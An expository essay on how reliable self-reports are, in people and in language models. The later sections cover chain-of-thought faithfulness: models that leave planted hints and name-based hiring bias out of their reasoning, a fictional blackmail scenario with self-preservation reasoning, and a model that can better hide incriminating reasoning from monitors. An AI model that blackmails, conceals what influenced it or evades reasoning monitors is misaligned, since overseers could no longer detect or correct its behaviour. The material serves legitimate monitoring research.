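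In 2025 Shuai Chang, Pearson and colleagues used brain scans to examine activity in the primary visual cortex while people tried to imagine patterns. They could tell which pattern a person was attempting about equally well in people with and without aphantasia, but the activity resembled that produced by actually seeing the pattern only in people with imagery. The researchers take this to mean that the visual cortex can hold information about a pattern without producing an image of it. A sceptic could reply that people with aphantasia do have an image but fail to notice it, as some researchers say about blindsight. The lack of resemblance to seeing is evidence against this reply, though how strong it is depends on what one thinks an unnoticed image would look like in a scan.

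Even a clear difference between groups may be weak evidence about one person. Suppose, using invented numbers, that people with imagery see the pattern they imagined 60% of the time on average and people without it 50%, with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points among individual scores in each group. With 15 people in one group and 200 in the other, chance would produce a difference that large in fewer than 1 in 1,000 studies. Now suppose a woman says she has no imagery, and we think there is a 50% chance she is right. About half of the people without imagery would score 50% or lower, but so would about 16% of those with it. A score in that range would raise the probability that she is right to about 76%, and a higher score would lower it to about 37%.

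The group average could also hide several mistaken reporters. If 3 of the 15 had ordinary imagery without realizing it, the expected average would rise only from 50% to 52%, too small a change to detect in a group of that size. To find those three, researchers would have to test each person many times, preferably with both the pupil and the rivalry test, because a person whose eyes respond unusually in one may respond normally in the other.

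## Do people know more about their own reasons than observers do?

Nisbett and Wilson (1977) argued in *Telling More Than We Can Know* that people have little or no direct access to the mental processes behind their judgments and choices. They used evidence from experiments that test whether a factor affects people's choices, whatever reasons people give. For example, closing the blinds for half the people who view a flat would show whether light affects their choice. Nisbett and Wilson accepted that people often give the right reason, but thought an outsider could usually have guessed it too.

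### Causes that people denied

One of their examples comes from an experiment that Nisbett and Stanley Schachter published in 1966. Participants took a series of electric shocks of increasing strength. Some first swallowed a placebo pill that the researchers said would cause palpitations, trembling hands and butterflies in the stomach. Shocks usually cause these symptoms, so the researchers expected these participants to blame the pill and tolerate stronger shocks. They did, taking four times as much current as participants who had only the shocks to blame.

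Afterwards, only 3 of 12 participants in the pill group said they had put their symptoms down to the pill. When the interviewer asked why they had taken so much shock, a typical answer was that the participant had built radios as a boy and perhaps got used to shocks. When the interviewer explained the theory, participants typically said that many people probably did think that way, but that they hadn't. They may have been right that they never thought about the pill, because the experiment shows only that what the researchers told them about it affected how much shock they took.

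In a second example, the researchers asked passers-by in shops to pick the best of four nightgowns (378 people) or four pairs of nylon stockings (52 people). People strongly favoured articles further to the right, and chose the rightmost stockings almost four times as often as the leftmost. Nobody gave position as a reason, and nearly everyone denied its influence when asked directly. The four pairs of stockings were identical, so differences in knit or sheerness could not have explained the choice. Nisbett and Wilson guess that people looked from left to right and held off choosing until they had seen most of the articles.

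People also named causes that had made no difference. In another study, 152 students read an extract from John Updike's novel *Rabbit, Run* in which a drunken mother accidentally lets her baby drown. Some read a version without a description of the baby's messy crib. Cutting the description had no detectable effect on how moving students found the extract, but 86% of those who had read the description said it had increased the impact. Students who had read the shorter version predicted the same effect when they saw the missing passage.

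These studies can't show how often people are wrong about their reasons, because Nisbett and Wilson chose situations in which they expected mistakes. They add that they were no better than their participants at predicting what would have an effect. For example, they were trying to influence the shoppers with smells when they discovered the effect of position by accident.

### When observers do just as well

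Nisbett and Wilson's most important evidence comes from observers. In experiments by Bibb Latané and John Darley, people were less likely to help someone in distress when others were present, but insisted that the others had not influenced them. People who only heard a description of the experiments also expected the presence of others to make no difference.

Nisbett and Nancy Bellows made the comparison in more detail. Their participants read a long file on a woman applying to be a counsellor at a crisis centre. The researchers varied whether the file said that she was attractive, had an excellent academic record, had spilled coffee on the interviewer's desk or had been in a serious car accident, and whether the reader expected to meet her. Readers rated how likeable, sympathetic, intelligent and flexible she seemed, then said how each fact had affected each rating. The observers, who never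 saw the file, answered general questions, such as how knowing that someone was attractive would affect how much they liked her.

The researchers averaged the readers' reports and the observers' predictions separately, then compared both with the actual effects of the five facts. The table gives the correlations.

| Rating | Readers' reports and actual effects | Readers' reports and observers' predictions |
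|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | 0.94 | 0.99 |
| Sympathy | 0.14 | 0.84 |
| Flexibility | 0.11 | 0.77 |
| Liking | −0.31 | 0.89 |

Readers were very accurate about what had affected their ratings of intelligence, but the observers were slightly more accurate, at 0.98. For the other ratings, the readers' reports were largely unrelated to the actual effects, and the observers were about as inaccurate. Nisbett and Wilson conclude that both groups applied the same culturally learned theories about what influences such judgments. They propose that a correct report should count as awareness only if it is more accurate than that of an observer who has a general description of the situation.

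Because observers were as accurate as the readers, the readers' accuracy can be explained without introspection, but the readers may still have had access to the process. Two people may both know that it is raining, one because she looked out of the window and the other because he read the forecast. *Subjects' access to cognitive processes* (1981) raises a related objection, that the similarity between participants and observers is a confounded test of access.

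Nisbett and Wilson can reply that the two groups made the same mistakes, which shouldn't happen if one group can observe its own reasons and the other has to infer them. Readers and observers agreed closely about what affects liking, and both were wrong. A study of word associations found the same pattern. Students who had memorized the pair "ocean–moon" were more likely to answer "Tide" when asked to name a detergent, but they explained that Tide was the best-known brand or that their mothers used it. Across eight such word pairs, observers' predictions resembled the students' reports about which pairs had influenced them, but both were slightly worse than useless as a guide to which pairs really had. As with the witnesses in the butler case, the shared errors suggest that both groups relied on the same source.

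### What the averages hid

Averages can hide what individuals know about themselves. Suppose the spilled coffee makes half the readers like the applicant two points more and the other half two points less, and each reader correctly reports her own change. The average effect and the average report are both zero. An observer who guesses that the coffee makes no difference will match the average report exactly, even though each reader knows how the coffee affected her and the observer doesn't.

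In 1978 Smith and Miller reanalysed Nisbett and Bellows's data and found what they considered clear evidence that people have access to their own reasons. According to MacCoun's *In Search of Introspection* (1983), they compared each reader's ratings with her own reports. Readers who said a fact had influenced them tended to give above-average ratings, and the correlations were small but statistically significant. This answers the claim that readers knew nothing specific to their own case. It is weaker evidence of introspection, because a reader who remembers giving a high rating could infer that something in the file must have impressed her, and so could an observer who saw her rating.

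The correlations in the table are also very imprecise, because each is based on only five facts. If we treat the five as a sample of the facts the researchers could have used, a correlation of 0.14 is compatible with a true value from about −0.85 to 0.91.

Another objection is that each reader saw only one version of the file, so she couldn't compare an applicant who spilled coffee with an identical one who didn't. Even the researchers could measure the effect only by comparing groups. According to Nihm's *Self-reports on mental processes*, when people fail to identify the variable that researchers manipulated, the researchers conclude that people don't understand the causes of their own behaviour. Critics dispute this inference. Nisbett and Lee Ross replied in 1980 that ordinary life doesn't offer such comparisons either. We meet a warm instructor or a cold one, never two who are otherwise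 identical. They added that someone who judges many versions could learn her own pattern by looking back at her answers. Researchers can allow for this by showing the same answers to an observer.

MacCoun describes several later studies in which each person made many judgments. In 1980, Peter White had people rate 32 fictitious characters and say how strongly each piece of information had affected how much they liked the character. Those who reported immediately were more accurate about three of the traits than those who reported a week later. This advantage disappeared when White averaged across people, as Nisbett had done. In 1981, Peter Wright and Peter Rip asked 140 high-school students and their parents to rank 32 invented colleges, then judge what had mattered to themselves and to each other. People judged what had mattered to them more accurately than their relatives did.

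But people scored individually don't always do better than observers. In a study by Weiss and Brown, women recorded their mood every day for two months, along with possible influences such as the weather and the day of the week. Their later judgments of what had affected their mood differed greatly from the pattern in their records, and outside observers made almost the same judgments. Timothy Wilson and colleagues obtained similar results in 1982. A plausible reason for the difference is that people compare colleges deliberately but don't choose their moods.

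### Defending the wrong choice

By 1987 White thought that further refining the observer comparison would probably be an "empty methodological exercise". One difficulty was that nobody could say what a genuine introspective report looked like. In *How something can be said about telling more than we can know*, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2006) instead collected reports that couldn't be genuine.

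Participants chose the more attractive of two women's faces in photographs, and on some trials the experimenter asked them to explain their choice. In some of those trials, the experimenter had used a card trick to swap the faces, so participants had to explain why they preferred the face they had just rejected. In the first study, published in 2005, participants noticed at most 26% of the swaps, including those they mentioned only in an interview afterwards. In a second study, 80 people had four seconds to choose between the faces in each of 15 pairs, and they noticed 27.5% of the swaps. Johansson and colleagues call this failure to notice *choice blindness*.

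When participants missed a swap, they usually gave reasons without difficulty. One said of the woman in the photo, "I like big eyes". Another said the face reminded them of a good friend. In the first study, raters who didn't know which choices were real found no difference between explanations of real and swapped choices in how emotional, detailed or certain they were. In the second, the researchers used word counts and a statistical analysis of the words' meanings to compare 228 explanations of real choices with 163 explanations of swapped ones, and found very few differences.

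The participant chose the first face, so she can't be remembering why she chose the second. Her explanation can still be fluent and confident, which makes those qualities poor evidence that someone remembers her reasons. But the experiment doesn't show that people invent their reasons for real choices. True and false explanations of why a face is attractive will naturally use many of the same words, so a similarity between them doesn't show that both are invented. Johansson and colleagues also had no independent record of why anyone had made a real choice, so they couldn't score the explanations for accuracy.

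Participants may also have been mistaken more about which face they had chosen than about why they liked it. Someone who really likes big eyes could, after seeing two strangers' faces for a few seconds, accept the wrong photograph and truthfully report what appealed to her in it.

In 2013 Claire Petitmengin and colleagues repeated the experiment, but for some choices an interviewer guided participants through a detailed description of how they had chosen. With this help, participants detected the swap in 80% of cases. The researchers concluded that people usually don't notice how they decide but can gain access to it with guidance. The detection rate doesn't show that the descriptions were accurate, because thinking longer about a choice could simply help people remember which face they picked.

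### A hundred choices and a paid observer

Morris and colleagues could score the accuracy of people's reports by comparing them with weights fitted to those people's choices. Their five studies included 723 people who made choices and 421 observers. In two studies people chose between hypothetical homes, and in a third between real films, which differed in qualities such as plot, dialogue and cinematography. Participants in the film study had some reason to choose carefully, because at the end they had to watch the trailer of one of the films they had chosen.

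The basic model assumes that people give each option a value by multiplying its score on each of the nine attributes (x) by how much they care about that attribute (w):

value = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₉x₉

A person with a weight of 0.75 for size and 0.20 for kitchen quality cares almost four times as much about an improvement in size as about an equal improvement in the kitchen. The researchers searched for the weights that best fitted the person's 100 choices, assuming that people usually, but not always, choose the option with the higher value.

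The researchers also fitted models of people who take shortcuts. Some people use only one attribute. Others give equal weight to every attribute they care about, or notice which home is better on each attribute but not by how much. Only 40% of participants used the full method. Earlier researchers had assumed that everyone did, so they probably marked some accurate reports as mistakes. Morris and colleagues also tested their analysis on simulated decision-makers whose weights they knew, and it recovered those weights almost perfectly. This test is a form of calibration, although real people may choose in ways that none of the models includes.

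The table gives the average correlation between a person's nine reported weights and the nine fitted ones.

| | Homes, same pairs for everyone | Homes, new pairs for each person | Films |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone who made choices | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.57 |
| Without people who used one attribute | 0.75 | 0.82 | 0.52 |
| Paid observers | about 0.63 | not tested | about 0.32 |

The second row matters because about half the participants in the housing studies used a single attribute, compared with 15% in the film study. Someone who went only by size could score a perfect 1 by saying so. Excluding these people lowered the averages only slightly, but the correlation between reported and fitted weights across all participants fell further, from 0.65 to 0.44 in the first housing study (1 is a perfect straight-line relationship). People also knew more than which attributes they had ignored. When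 the researchers counted only each person's three highest-weighted attributes, the average correlations were still 0.71, 0.80 and 0.42.

Participants were less accurate about how they chose. Between 35% and 47% correctly reported all their shortcuts, or the lack of them, compared with about 17% expected by chance.

Each observer followed all 100 of one person's choices, pressing the same buttons, then answered the same questions on that person's behalf. Observers had the stronger incentive because they were paid more for greater accuracy, while the people who made the choices were not. The observers' average correlation was still lower than the choosers' by 0.17 for homes and 0.25 for films, and the approximate figures in the table come from these differences. For homes, people's reports about themselves explained twice as much of the variation in the fitted weights as observers' reports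 did, and for films they explained five times as much.

Observers still did well with homes, so someone watching could have worked out much of what people said about their choices. People who chose by a single attribute may have narrowed the gap, since their reasons should be easy for an observer to identify. The gap was larger for films, where few people chose this way. That fits this explanation, but homes and films also differ in many other ways.

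Morris and colleagues also asked 147 decision scientists to predict the results for homes. Their average forecast for the correlation was 0.44, about half the true figure. The highest forecast was 0.80, made by only three of them, and senior faculty predicted 0.32. But the scientists predicted on average that 36% of people would report their method correctly, which was almost exactly right. They seriously underrated how well people know what matters to them, but they didn't underrate people's knowledge of their choices in general.

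### Knowing your tastes and knowing why you chose

The gap between choosers and observers could come from what choosers already knew about their own tastes, rather than from watching themselves decide. Someone who has always hated small homes could report a high weight for size without noticing anything about these particular choices. Morris and colleagues doubt this explanation because people with more experience of choosing homes or films were no more accurate, and observers demographically similar to the chooser did no better than others. But two people of the same age and background can want very different homes, so demographic similarity is a crude substitute for knowing someone's tastes.

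In a 1977 discussion of studies of how stockbrokers weigh financial information, Nisbett and Wilson proposed a better control: asking people for their weights before they see any cases. If those weights matched the weights fitted to their choices as well as the later reports did, the later reports would show that people know their own tastes, but not that they had learned anything by observing their choices. Morris and colleagues suggest a different test. Subtle visual cues can change how people weigh attributes in ways they wouldn't expect, so accurate reports of such a change would be hard to explain by prior knowledge.

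Nisbett and Wilson could accept some of the new results without giving up their theory. They granted that people know what they are attending to and what they intend, and that this sometimes makes them more accurate than observers. They called this access to the "content" of the mind and denied only access to its "processes". On this view, a woman who decides to choose a home by its size and later says so is reporting an intention. Smith and Miller objected that such a theory can't be proved wrong, because its defenders can always classify an accurate report as a report of content. The objection seems fair unless someone defines "process" before seeing the results. An observer can decide whether to believe a report without settling this dispute, by asking whether the reporter knows something that watching her would not reveal, as was true of the people choosing homes and films.

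### When people have the advantage

The tasks in Morris and colleagues' studies made accurate reports unusually easy. The screen listed every attribute by name, and each was an ordinary reason for choosing a home or a film. The researchers told participants at the start to pay attention to how they were choosing, but didn't tell them they would have to report it. By contrast, shoppers picking stockings made a single choice, influenced by something nobody would offer as a reason.

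Nisbett and Wilson predicted part of this pattern. They thought people would be accurate when the true influences were easy to notice and seemed plausible, and when few other plausible explanations could mislead them. But they expected these conditions to help observers just as much. The newer results suggest that people gain more than observers when they weigh the options deliberately and want different things, because an observer then can't rely on what most people care about.

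Delay probably makes reports worse, as White's comparison suggests. Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon argued in 1980 that people report their thoughts best while the thoughts are still in short-term memory. It is less clear whether paying closer attention helps. When MacCoun told some participants to attend carefully to a judgment task and others to think aloud, neither group was significantly more accurate than people given no special instructions.

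Individual accuracy in Morris and colleagues' studies ranged from nearly perfect to worse than chance, and questionnaires about introspection did not predict who would do well, so how insightful people consider themselves seems to be no guide to their accuracy. The results for homes give some reason to believe the woman who rented the flat if she says that she cared more about light than about the size of the bedroom, particularly if she had compared many flats and her friends had seen only the one she took. But suppose it was also the last flat she saw that day, and the order of viewings affects people as the position of the stockings did. She and her friends would probably deny that this had influenced her, while a letting agent with records of a thousand viewings might recognise the effect.

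## Is reasoning written down as it happens more reliable than an explanation given afterwards?

The woman's friends could have gone to the viewings with her and asked her to say whatever came into her head. A recording of this would have some advantages over the reason she gave later, because she would have had less time to forget and nobody would have asked her to justify anything. But talking might have changed which flat she took. Language models produce something like this recording whenever they write a chain of thought.

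### Speaking what is already in words

Ericsson and Simon (1980), in *Verbal Reports as Data*, proposed a model of when thinking aloud is harmless. In their model, short-term memory holds the few items a person is attending to, perhaps four at a time, and people can report an item while it is there. Some items also pass into long-term memory, where people may or may not find them again, and the rest are lost.

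If you multiply 17 by 45 in your head, you will probably hold a 7, a carried 3 and the intermediate result 315 at various moments. These are already in words, so you can say them as they come. Ericsson and Simon call this Level 1 verbalization and predict that it will neither slow you down nor change how you do the sum. Describing where you picture your sofa going in a new flat is Level 2, because you first have to find words for the picture. That takes time and you may leave things out, but you should still go through the same steps. Level 3 includes requests for things you would not otherwise have attended to, such as a reason for each decision. You then have to work out something new, which may change what you do next.

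The experiments they reviewed mostly fit this model. In a 1973 study by Karpf, 40 people thought aloud while working out which feature distinguished pairs of letters, and 20 worked in silence. The two groups solved about the same number of problems, but the people who talked took about 50% longer. Asking for reasons had a larger effect. In 1962 Gagné and Smith gave people the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving a stack of disks between pegs. Those who had to state a reason for every move on the easier versions later did much better on a six-disk version. Wilder and Harvey found in 1971 that people who gave their reasons silently improved just as much, so the benefit seems to come from looking for reasons rather than from speaking.

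Ericsson and Simon thought this also explained many of the inaccurate reports that Nisbett and Wilson had collected. Participants had to guess because they were asked about things they had never attended to. The wording of a question matters for the same reason. If you ask someone whether she was trying to clear the top row of a puzzle first, she can say yes without remembering anything. If she mentions that goal unprompted while working, it is much more likely to have been on her mind.

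### Does thinking aloud change the thinking?

*Do Procedures for Verbal Reporting of Thinking Have to Be Reactive?* (Fox, Ericsson and Best, 2011) combined 94 studies, with nearly 3,500 participants, that compared people who gave verbal reports with people who did the same task in silence. The correlation between thinking aloud and performance was −0.03, which is indistinguishable from zero. But people who had to describe or explain their thinking performed better than those who worked in silence. Every kind of reporting tended to make people slower.

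The average result is reassuring, although one of the three was testing his own theory. But an average near zero can hide large effects that cancel out. In *The validity of verbal protocols*, Russo, Johnson and Stephens (1989) had 24 students do four kinds of task. Thinking aloud raised their accuracy by 20 percentage points when they chose the better of two gambles, and lowered it by 14 points when they added three three-digit numbers in their heads. It made no significant difference to their accuracy on anagrams or puzzles about patterns in pictures, or to the average across all four tasks. Ericsson and Simon's model gives some reason to expect trouble with the addition, which puts a heavy load on memory, but not with the gambles. Russo and colleagues suggest that people took fewer shortcuts with the tedious multiplication in the gambles when someone was listening. Only six people did each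 task while thinking aloud, so the sizes of these effects are uncertain.

If talking makes someone choose more carefully, her commentary may still be accurate. If it is, it is good evidence of how she made that choice but weaker evidence of how she chooses when she is alone.

Russo and colleagues also collected reports immediately after each problem. Students who saw only their own answer made 25% fewer statements about the additions than students who thought aloud, and 74% fewer about the picture puzzles. They had apparently forgotten within seconds much of what they did. Students who saw the original sum again reported an average of 5.2 early steps for each addition, compared with 3.6 from those who thought aloud and 0.6 from those who saw only their answer. The students who thought aloud may have skipped some steps, but it seems more likely that those who saw the sum again used it to work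 out what they must have done, as anyone else looking at the sum could have.

### How a chain of thought differs from thinking aloud

When people think aloud, most of the thinking would happen even if they said nothing. A chain of thought is closer to working on paper, because the model can use a number it has written down in the rest of the calculation.

Ericsson and Simon note that people also tend to fall silent when a problem becomes difficult, which is when an observer would most like to hear from them. Models may be more informative at that point. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2025) argues that a model has to write out its reasoning to succeed at a task that is hard enough. If the task is easy, the model may reach the answer in its hidden state and then write a justification that played no part in it.

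When Claude added 36 and 59, an easy task of this kind, it wrongly said it had carried the 1. Ericsson and Simon describe something similar in people. An adult who adds 3 and 4 retrieves the 7 directly from memory, so no steps pass through short-term memory for her to report. If you insist on an explanation, she may tell you how children learn to add. Practice makes more of a person's thinking automatic, so an expert can sometimes report less than a beginner.

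Claude's false explanation would have been a fair description of its working if it had written "6 plus 9 is 15, carry the 1" before answering and then used the written 1 to get the 9 in 95. To find out whether a model uses what it has written, researchers have to change something, such as the written steps, and see whether the answer changes.

Training also doesn't push models to record their reasoning accurately. Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026), in *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, point out that developers train the reasoning largely to produce correct final answers. A model can answer correctly while leaving out something that influenced it.

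### Planting a hint

A planted-hint test measures how often a model acknowledges in its chain of thought that a hint influenced its answer. Researchers ask a model a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint added, such as "A professor thinks the answer is (B)." If the model switches to B, they conclude that the hint influenced it and check whether it acknowledges this in its chain of thought. The score is the percentage of switched answers for which it does.

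In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) traces this method of testing explanations to Turpin and colleagues, who showed in 2023 that features such as a pattern in the positions of the correct answers could sway models without appearing in their explanations. In 2025, Chen and colleagues tried six kinds of hint on two models trained to reason at length. When a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged it 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time.

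Young used the same six kinds of hint on 12 models with published weights, asking each 498 questions. The hints changed 10,276 answers, about 29% of the total. The rate of acknowledgement ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and depended more on the model's developer and training than on its size. It also varied with the kind of hint, and was only 53.9% for hints that encouraged the model to agree with someone.

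These percentages depend partly on how the answers are classified. Young had earlier applied three classification methods to the same 10,276 answers, and the overall rates differed by up to 12.9 percentage points. On the hints about agreeing with someone, some of the methods agreed with each other hardly more often than chance. A model might write "the professor suggests B, but let me check" and then choose B for what appear to be its own reasons, and it isn't obvious how to classify such an answer.

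The test also measures only a hit rate, which is how often a model mentions a hint that changed its answer. It can't show how often a model credits a hint that made no difference, as most of Nisbett and Wilson's readers did with the baby's messy crib. Suppose that a hint changes the answer 29% of the time and that models wrongly credit it in 10% of the other cases (an assumed figure). If the best model in Young's study doesn't mention the hint, the probability that the hint changed its answer falls from 29% to about 4%. If the worst model doesn't mention it, the probability falls only to about 21%, so that model's silence is very weak evidence that the hint had no effect.

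It can also be unclear whether the hint caused the answer. If a model picks B 20% of the time without a hint and 30% of the time with one, it would have given about two thirds of its B answers without the hint, and a chain of thought that leaves the hint out may be accurate. *Unspoken Hints* (2025) describes a design that largely avoids this problem for mathematics. The researchers made each wrong hint by multiplying the correct answer by a random number and adding another. If the correct answer is 48 and the hint is 137, a model that answers 137 almost certainly took it from the hint.

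A keyword search in Young's study found references to the hint in about 87.5% of the chains of thought, which models write while working, but in only about 28.6% of the final answers they then give the user. Young concludes that models recognize the hint's influence and systematically suppress it. That seems too strong, because a keyword shows only that the model mentioned the hint, and a final answer may omit the hint simply because it omits most of the working. Still, someone who reads only the final answer will usually not learn that there was a hint, but could learn it from the reasoning.

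### What an unmentioned hint does to the reasoning

A hint that a model never mentions might change its answer directly, or by changing the reasoning the model writes. Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) tested which happens in *Thought Branches*. They chose 40 questions on which a hint about a professor's supposed opinion made a small DeepSeek model more likely to give a particular wrong answer. For each question, they took one chain of thought that reached the wrong answer without mentioning the professor. They gave the model the question without the hint, followed by the first sentence of that chain, and had it finish the reasoning 100 times. They then repeated this with the first two sentences, the first three, and so on.

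The model gave the wrong answer more often as it was shown more of the old reasoning, although it could no longer see the hint. The increase was usually gradual, with no single sentence responsible for it. The professor's opinion seems to have influenced many small decisions, such as which fact to recall and whether to reconsider. Across all the questions, models that had seen a hint wrote "Wait" 30% less often. Macar and colleagues call this "nudged reasoning". The written steps did lead to the answer, but they don't show what pushed the reasoning in that direction.

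In a study of hiring decisions, Macar and colleagues gave the model Qwen3-8B identical résumés under names that suggested different ethnicities and genders. Chains of thought almost never mention such influences, but the names changed which considerations the model wrote down, and these changes helped explain the bias in its decisions. An employer who read one chain of thought might find only a reasonable remark that the candidate's last job was more senior. She would have to compare hundreds of chains to discover the bias.

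### Reasons that make no difference

Models also write down reasons that seem to have little effect on what they do. Macar and colleagues studied a fictional scenario in which models sometimes blackmail an employee. The models' chains of thought included sentences such as "My survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations," from which a reader would naturally conclude that the model acted to preserve itself.

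The researchers tested this by having the model replace each sentence with a different one and continue from there, 100 times per sentence. Models often repeated a removed idea a few lines later, so the researchers kept removing it until it did not return. This took about one to four attempts for sentences about self-preservation, and without them the models chose blackmail about as often as before. Removing sentences that set out a plan, such as emailing the employee about his affair, had a larger effect.

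This is good evidence that the models didn't need to write about survival in order to choose blackmail. It is weaker evidence that survival had nothing to do with it, because a goal could influence the hidden state without appearing in the text. The model often ignored sentences that the researchers wrote and inserted into its reasoning, for example to raise an ethical doubt. Similar sentences that the model had produced itself had much larger effects, in some cases eliminating blackmail. Earlier experiments that edited chains of thought by hand may therefore have underestimated how much models rely on them.

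### Readable, complete and causally used

A chain of thought can be easy to read, contain every step needed to reach the answer, and affect the answer, but it may do any one of these without the others. Emmons and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed scoring the first two from 0 to 4. *Legibility* is whether the person who asked the question could follow the reasoning. Gibberish and reasoning in a different language from the question both score 0. *Coverage* is whether the text contains all the reasoning that person would need to reach the same answer. A complete proof in Chinese, in reply to a question in English, could therefore score 0 for legibility and 4 for coverage.

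Another language model does the scoring. To check it, the researchers damaged good chains of thought in known ways, such as putting them into code or deleting paragraphs, and the relevant score fell each time. They then scored five models on difficult tests in science, mathematics and abstract puzzles, counting only correct answers. The table gives the average scores as percentages of the maximum.

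| Model | Legibility | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 99.8% | 99.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 99.9% | 97.9% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 99.7% | 96.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 99.2% | 98.1% |
| Qwen3 235B | 97.3% | 95.3% |

These scores are high, but they don't measure whether the model used the reasoning, as Emmons and colleagues acknowledge. Claude's account of carrying the 1 would presumably have earned full marks for both, as would a correct proof that a model wrote after taking the answer from a hint.

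Whether a chain of thought is complete depends on who is reading it. Roytburg and colleagues tested about 84,000 chains of thought from 12 stronger models. They gave two small models progressively longer openings of each chain and recorded how often the small models could finish the problem correctly. GPT-OSS 120B was the most accurate of the 12 at solving the problems, and Emmons and colleagues had scored its coverage at 96.7%, yet its reasoning ranked eleventh for helping the small models. A capable reader can fill in missing steps without noticing. More accurate models tended to be somewhat less helpful (rank correlation −0.39), but there were clear exceptions, such as Kimi-K2-Thinking, which was the third most accurate and the most helpful.

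### Frontier models in late 2026

The models in that table date from 2025, and newer evidence is less encouraging. *Monitorability* is how well someone can detect misbehaviour by reading a model's chain of thought. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published on 3 September with the release of GPT-6 Astra, reports that Astra is less monitorable than GPT-5.6 Sol. The company's longer model card describes "a substantial decrease" compared with previous models, according to The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*.

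OpenAI found that Astra can better control what it writes in its chain of thought and is less likely to include incriminating information. This makes its chain of thought less like thinking aloud, which is useful partly because people say things before considering how they will sound. Readers of Astra's reasoning therefore have more reason to ask whether it is sincere as well as complete.

The decrease doesn't mean that Astra's reasoning has become unreadable, since a chain of thought can be readable and still leave out what a monitor is looking for. OpenAI's overview gives no scores for legibility or coverage. The findings also come largely from tests in which OpenAI instructed the model to avoid detection. The company saw no evidence that Astra hides reasoning inside unrelated text, and it reports that the model breaks safety and security restrictions less often than its predecessor. OpenAI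 still concludes that developers need ways to check models without relying on the chain of thought.

Outsiders will find it hard to check these claims because developers often release only a summary of the reasoning, written afterwards. Roytburg and colleagues left GPT-5, Claude 4.5 Sonnet and Gemini 3 Flash out of their study for this reason.

Future model designs could make the problem worse. Fortune (2026) reported that Astra uses looped Transformers, which pass the hidden state through the same layers several times, so they can do more computation before writing anything. Several safety experts told the magazine they worried less about Astra itself than about other companies extending the technique until models' reasoning becomes completely opaque. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, urged the company to lead work on an industry standard for keeping chains of thought monitorable.

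## Do language models know more about themselves than other models do?

If a model leaves something out of its chain of thought, developers can still ask it what influenced its answer, or how it would act in another situation. To test whether the reply contains anything an outsider couldn't have worked out, researchers can use a second model as the outsider, like Morris and colleagues' paid observers, and give both models the same training.

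### Self-prediction and cross-prediction

The standard version of this test comes from Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024), in *Looking Inward*. They recorded how a model such as Meta's Llama 70B continued a short text. In a separate conversation, they showed it the same text and asked about a property of the response it would give, without letting it write a chain of thought. For example, if the model would continue "Near the summits of Mount" with "Fuji" and was asked for the second character of its response, the correct answer would be "u". Other questions were whether it would give an even number or choose the option that made more money. They asked about a property because a model could give the whole response just by continuing the text.

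In self-prediction, a model predicts its own behaviour, and in cross-prediction, another model predicts it. Binder and colleagues fine-tuned Llama on 30,000 questions about its own behaviour, paired with the correct answers. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on the same number and mix of questions about Llama, then tested both models on new sets of texts. If Llama had only learned patterns from the examples, GPT-4o should have learned them too.

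Llama predicted its own behaviour correctly 48.5% of the time, while GPT-4o, the more capable model, predicted Llama's correctly 31.8% of the time. With the roles reversed, GPT-4o scored 49.4% on itself and Llama scored 36.6% on GPT-4o. One model being better at the task can't explain a gap in both directions. A lack of training examples doesn't explain GPT-4o's lower score on Llama either. When the researchers varied the amount of training, its accuracy on Llama levelled off at about 35% after 10,000 examples.

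The models also seemed to predict their own behavior using information that wasn't in the training examples. Suppose a model asked to name an animal answers "cat" 60% of the time, "bear" 30% and "bat" 10%. If it predicted itself perfectly, it would give a 70% chance that the second letter of its answer is "a". The training examples gave only the most likely answer, yet on a task like this Llama's predicted probabilities were off by an average of 8.7 points, compared with 21.3 for cross-prediction.

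These models had an advantage, but they weren't reliable. Before fine-tuning, they did hardly better than always guessing the most common answer, and even after it they were wrong about themselves half the time. They also failed when the answer would be long. For example, they couldn't usefully predict the sentiment of a film review they would write, or the name of the main character in a story. GPT-4o was even slightly better than Llama at predicting whether Llama would change its answer after a user asked "Are you sure?" (76.5% to 74.5%), which is much more useful to know about a model than the second letter of its reply.

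### An almost identical observer

A woman might predict what she will order in a restaurant better than a stranger does. But if her identical twin could predict it equally well by considering her own tastes, the woman's success doesn't show that she knows anything specific to herself. GPT-4o and Llama are more like strangers than twins. *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (Song, Mahowald and Hu, 2025) looked for a self-advantage among 21 models with published weights, including near-twins that differed only in the random numbers their training started from.

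They took pairs of sentences, S₁ and S₂, that differed in one point of grammar, and measured each model's preference between them from the probability, P, that it gave to each sentence:

direct preference = log P(S₁) − log P(S₂)

Song and colleagues also asked each model which sentence was better English, and measured how strongly it favoured each reply. If a model's replies draw on its own probabilities, they should follow those probabilities more closely than they follow a near-twin's. But the correlation between a model's replies and its own probabilities never exceeded 0.25, and similar models' probabilities predicted the replies about as well. The result was the same when the researchers asked which word should come next, even after strings of random words, where there is no correct answer that would make the models agree.

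The models answered both kinds of question accurately, so they hadn't misunderstood them. But a question about good English isn't really a question about a model's own probabilities. A person can recognise that a sentence is grammatical even if she would never say it. Some of the near-twins' probabilities were also so alike that self-knowledge could have added very little.

This result doesn't contradict the earlier one, because Song and colleagues didn't train their models to describe themselves, and Binder and colleagues' models also did poorly before such training. But it suggests another reason GPT-4o failed to predict Llama. GPT-4o may keep falling back on what it would say itself. A model nearly identical to Llama, fine-tuned on the same 30,000 examples, would predict Llama much better.

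### Classifiers that see only the input

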